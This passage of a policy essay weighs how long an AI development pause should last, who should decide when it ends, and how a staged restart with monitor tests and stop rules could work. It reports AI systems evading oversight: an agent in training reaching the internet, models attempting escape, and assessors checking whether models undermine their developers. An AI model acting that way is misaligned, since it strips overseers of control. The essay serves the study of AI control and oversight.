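A simple calculation shows what else they disagree about. Let a successful transition to advanced AI be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a pause and 10% with one, but there is a chance q that the pause never ends. If a world that never builds advanced AI is worth v, the pause is worthwhile when

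0.9 × (1 − q) + q × v > 0.8

If v is 0.1, because nearly everything good depends on advanced AI, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 12.5%. If v is 0.5, that chance can be as high as 25%. If v is above 0.8, the pause is worthwhile even if it certainly lasts forever. The numbers are invented and leave out the losses from a delay that does end, but they show how two people who agree about the danger can disagree about the pause because they assign different values to v.

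People who care about future generations may accept a very long delay but not a permanent one. About two decades ago, Bostrom concluded that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by one percentage point. His reasoning assumes people eventually get the delayed benefits.

OpenAI already supports an open-ended restriction of this kind on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's argument that companies should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI also wants the decision to depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. This rule is much easier to accept than a halt to all frontier training because nobody has to give up an existing product to follow it.

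Supporters of a broader pause are right that a date alone is not enough to end it. But legislators could require a vote every year or two to continue it, and make reviewers publish which parts of the safety case are still missing. The pause could still last a very long time, but someone would have to defend it at each vote.

### Who should decide

Developers know the most about their own systems and have the most to gain from restarting. Even three senior approvals at OpenAI would all come from its own employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the decision to a rocket launch, in which a single station can hold the countdown. They want companies to name the people who can stop a run. Naming them would make internal approvals more meaningful, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

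Outside assessors are more independent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training has encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether demanding tests bring out this behaviour, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

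OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, but it cannot stop a training run. Four months is also about the gap between models when development runs at full speed, so a review that has to finish before each restart would need a larger team or a slower schedule.

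A regulator could turn the assessors' findings into a binding decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when staff start using it. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could follow clear procedures to block training, internal use or release. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, which Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sets out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Either company could still dislike the rules Congress eventually wrote.

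If a joint pause can end only when both the United States and China approve, either can keep it going indefinitely. If either can restart development alone, the pause ends as soon as one of them wants it to.

In aviation, an international body sets common rules and national regulators make sure that companies follow them, as The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* explains. For AI, the international body could define what counts as good evidence, as OpenAI wants international standards to do. But aviation's global body began work in 1947, three years after the convention that created its framework, so a two-year pause could end before a similar body for AI was ready.

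According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. It could start sooner, but the companies would then help write the test they have to pass. A national regulator seems best placed to make the final decision, provided it relies on independent assessors and publishes its reasons. In a joint pause, each country's regulator would also need to accept evidence that the other side's experts could check.

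### Restarting in stages

Even a good safety case includes predictions about models that do not exist yet. Developers can test these predictions by restarting in stages, each of which produces evidence for the next.

| Stage | What developers may do | What they must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small training runs with no internet connection | Monitors catch staged incidents, and staff can stop a run in time |
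| 2 | One larger run, with a stop at each checkpoint | The new model cannot break out, and safeguards work about as well as predicted |
| 3 | Use by a few employees, with limited tools | Several weeks of monitored work reveal no serious surprises |
| 4 | Wider internal use, then release | Outside assessors confirm the results |

OpenAI followed part of this order in August, but about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, an agent in training reached the internet. Small runs are useful but cannot reveal every problem. The third stage matters for the same reason, since OpenAI's earlier tests missed failures in its long-running model that later appeared in internal use.

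A staged restart adds many months. If each stage of training allows 2.3 times as much effective computing as the last, developers need three steps to use up a 12-fold overhang and six to use up a 144-fold overhang. If outsiders need 11 weeks to study each new model, as METR did at Anthropic, their reviews alone take about eight months in the first case and 15 in the second. Governments that want a two-year pause should therefore plan for more than three years before companies are back at full scale.

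The rules also need to set out in advance what would stop training again. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a fixed level, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic.

The level has to allow for chance. Suppose inspectors stage 100 incidents at each step and the monitor has a true miss rate of 1%. A rule that stops training after a single miss would do so 63% of the time. A rule that allows up to three misses would stop training only about 2% of the time with this monitor, and about 74% of the time with one that misses 5%. Regulators could add a separate rule for real incidents that stops training after one serious escape.

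Mowshowitz wants attempts to count as incidents even if the safeguards stop them or the model gives up. Otherwise a developer could report no incidents while its models were trying to escape every week. A rising number of attempts would also be an early warning to reviewers that alignment was getting worse, even while containment still worked.

When a rule stops training, the developer should go back to the last version that passed and repeat that stage. Inspectors should also test the shut-off at each stage without telling staff in advance. OpenAI did not find out that its automatic shut-off didn't work until September, when it needed it.
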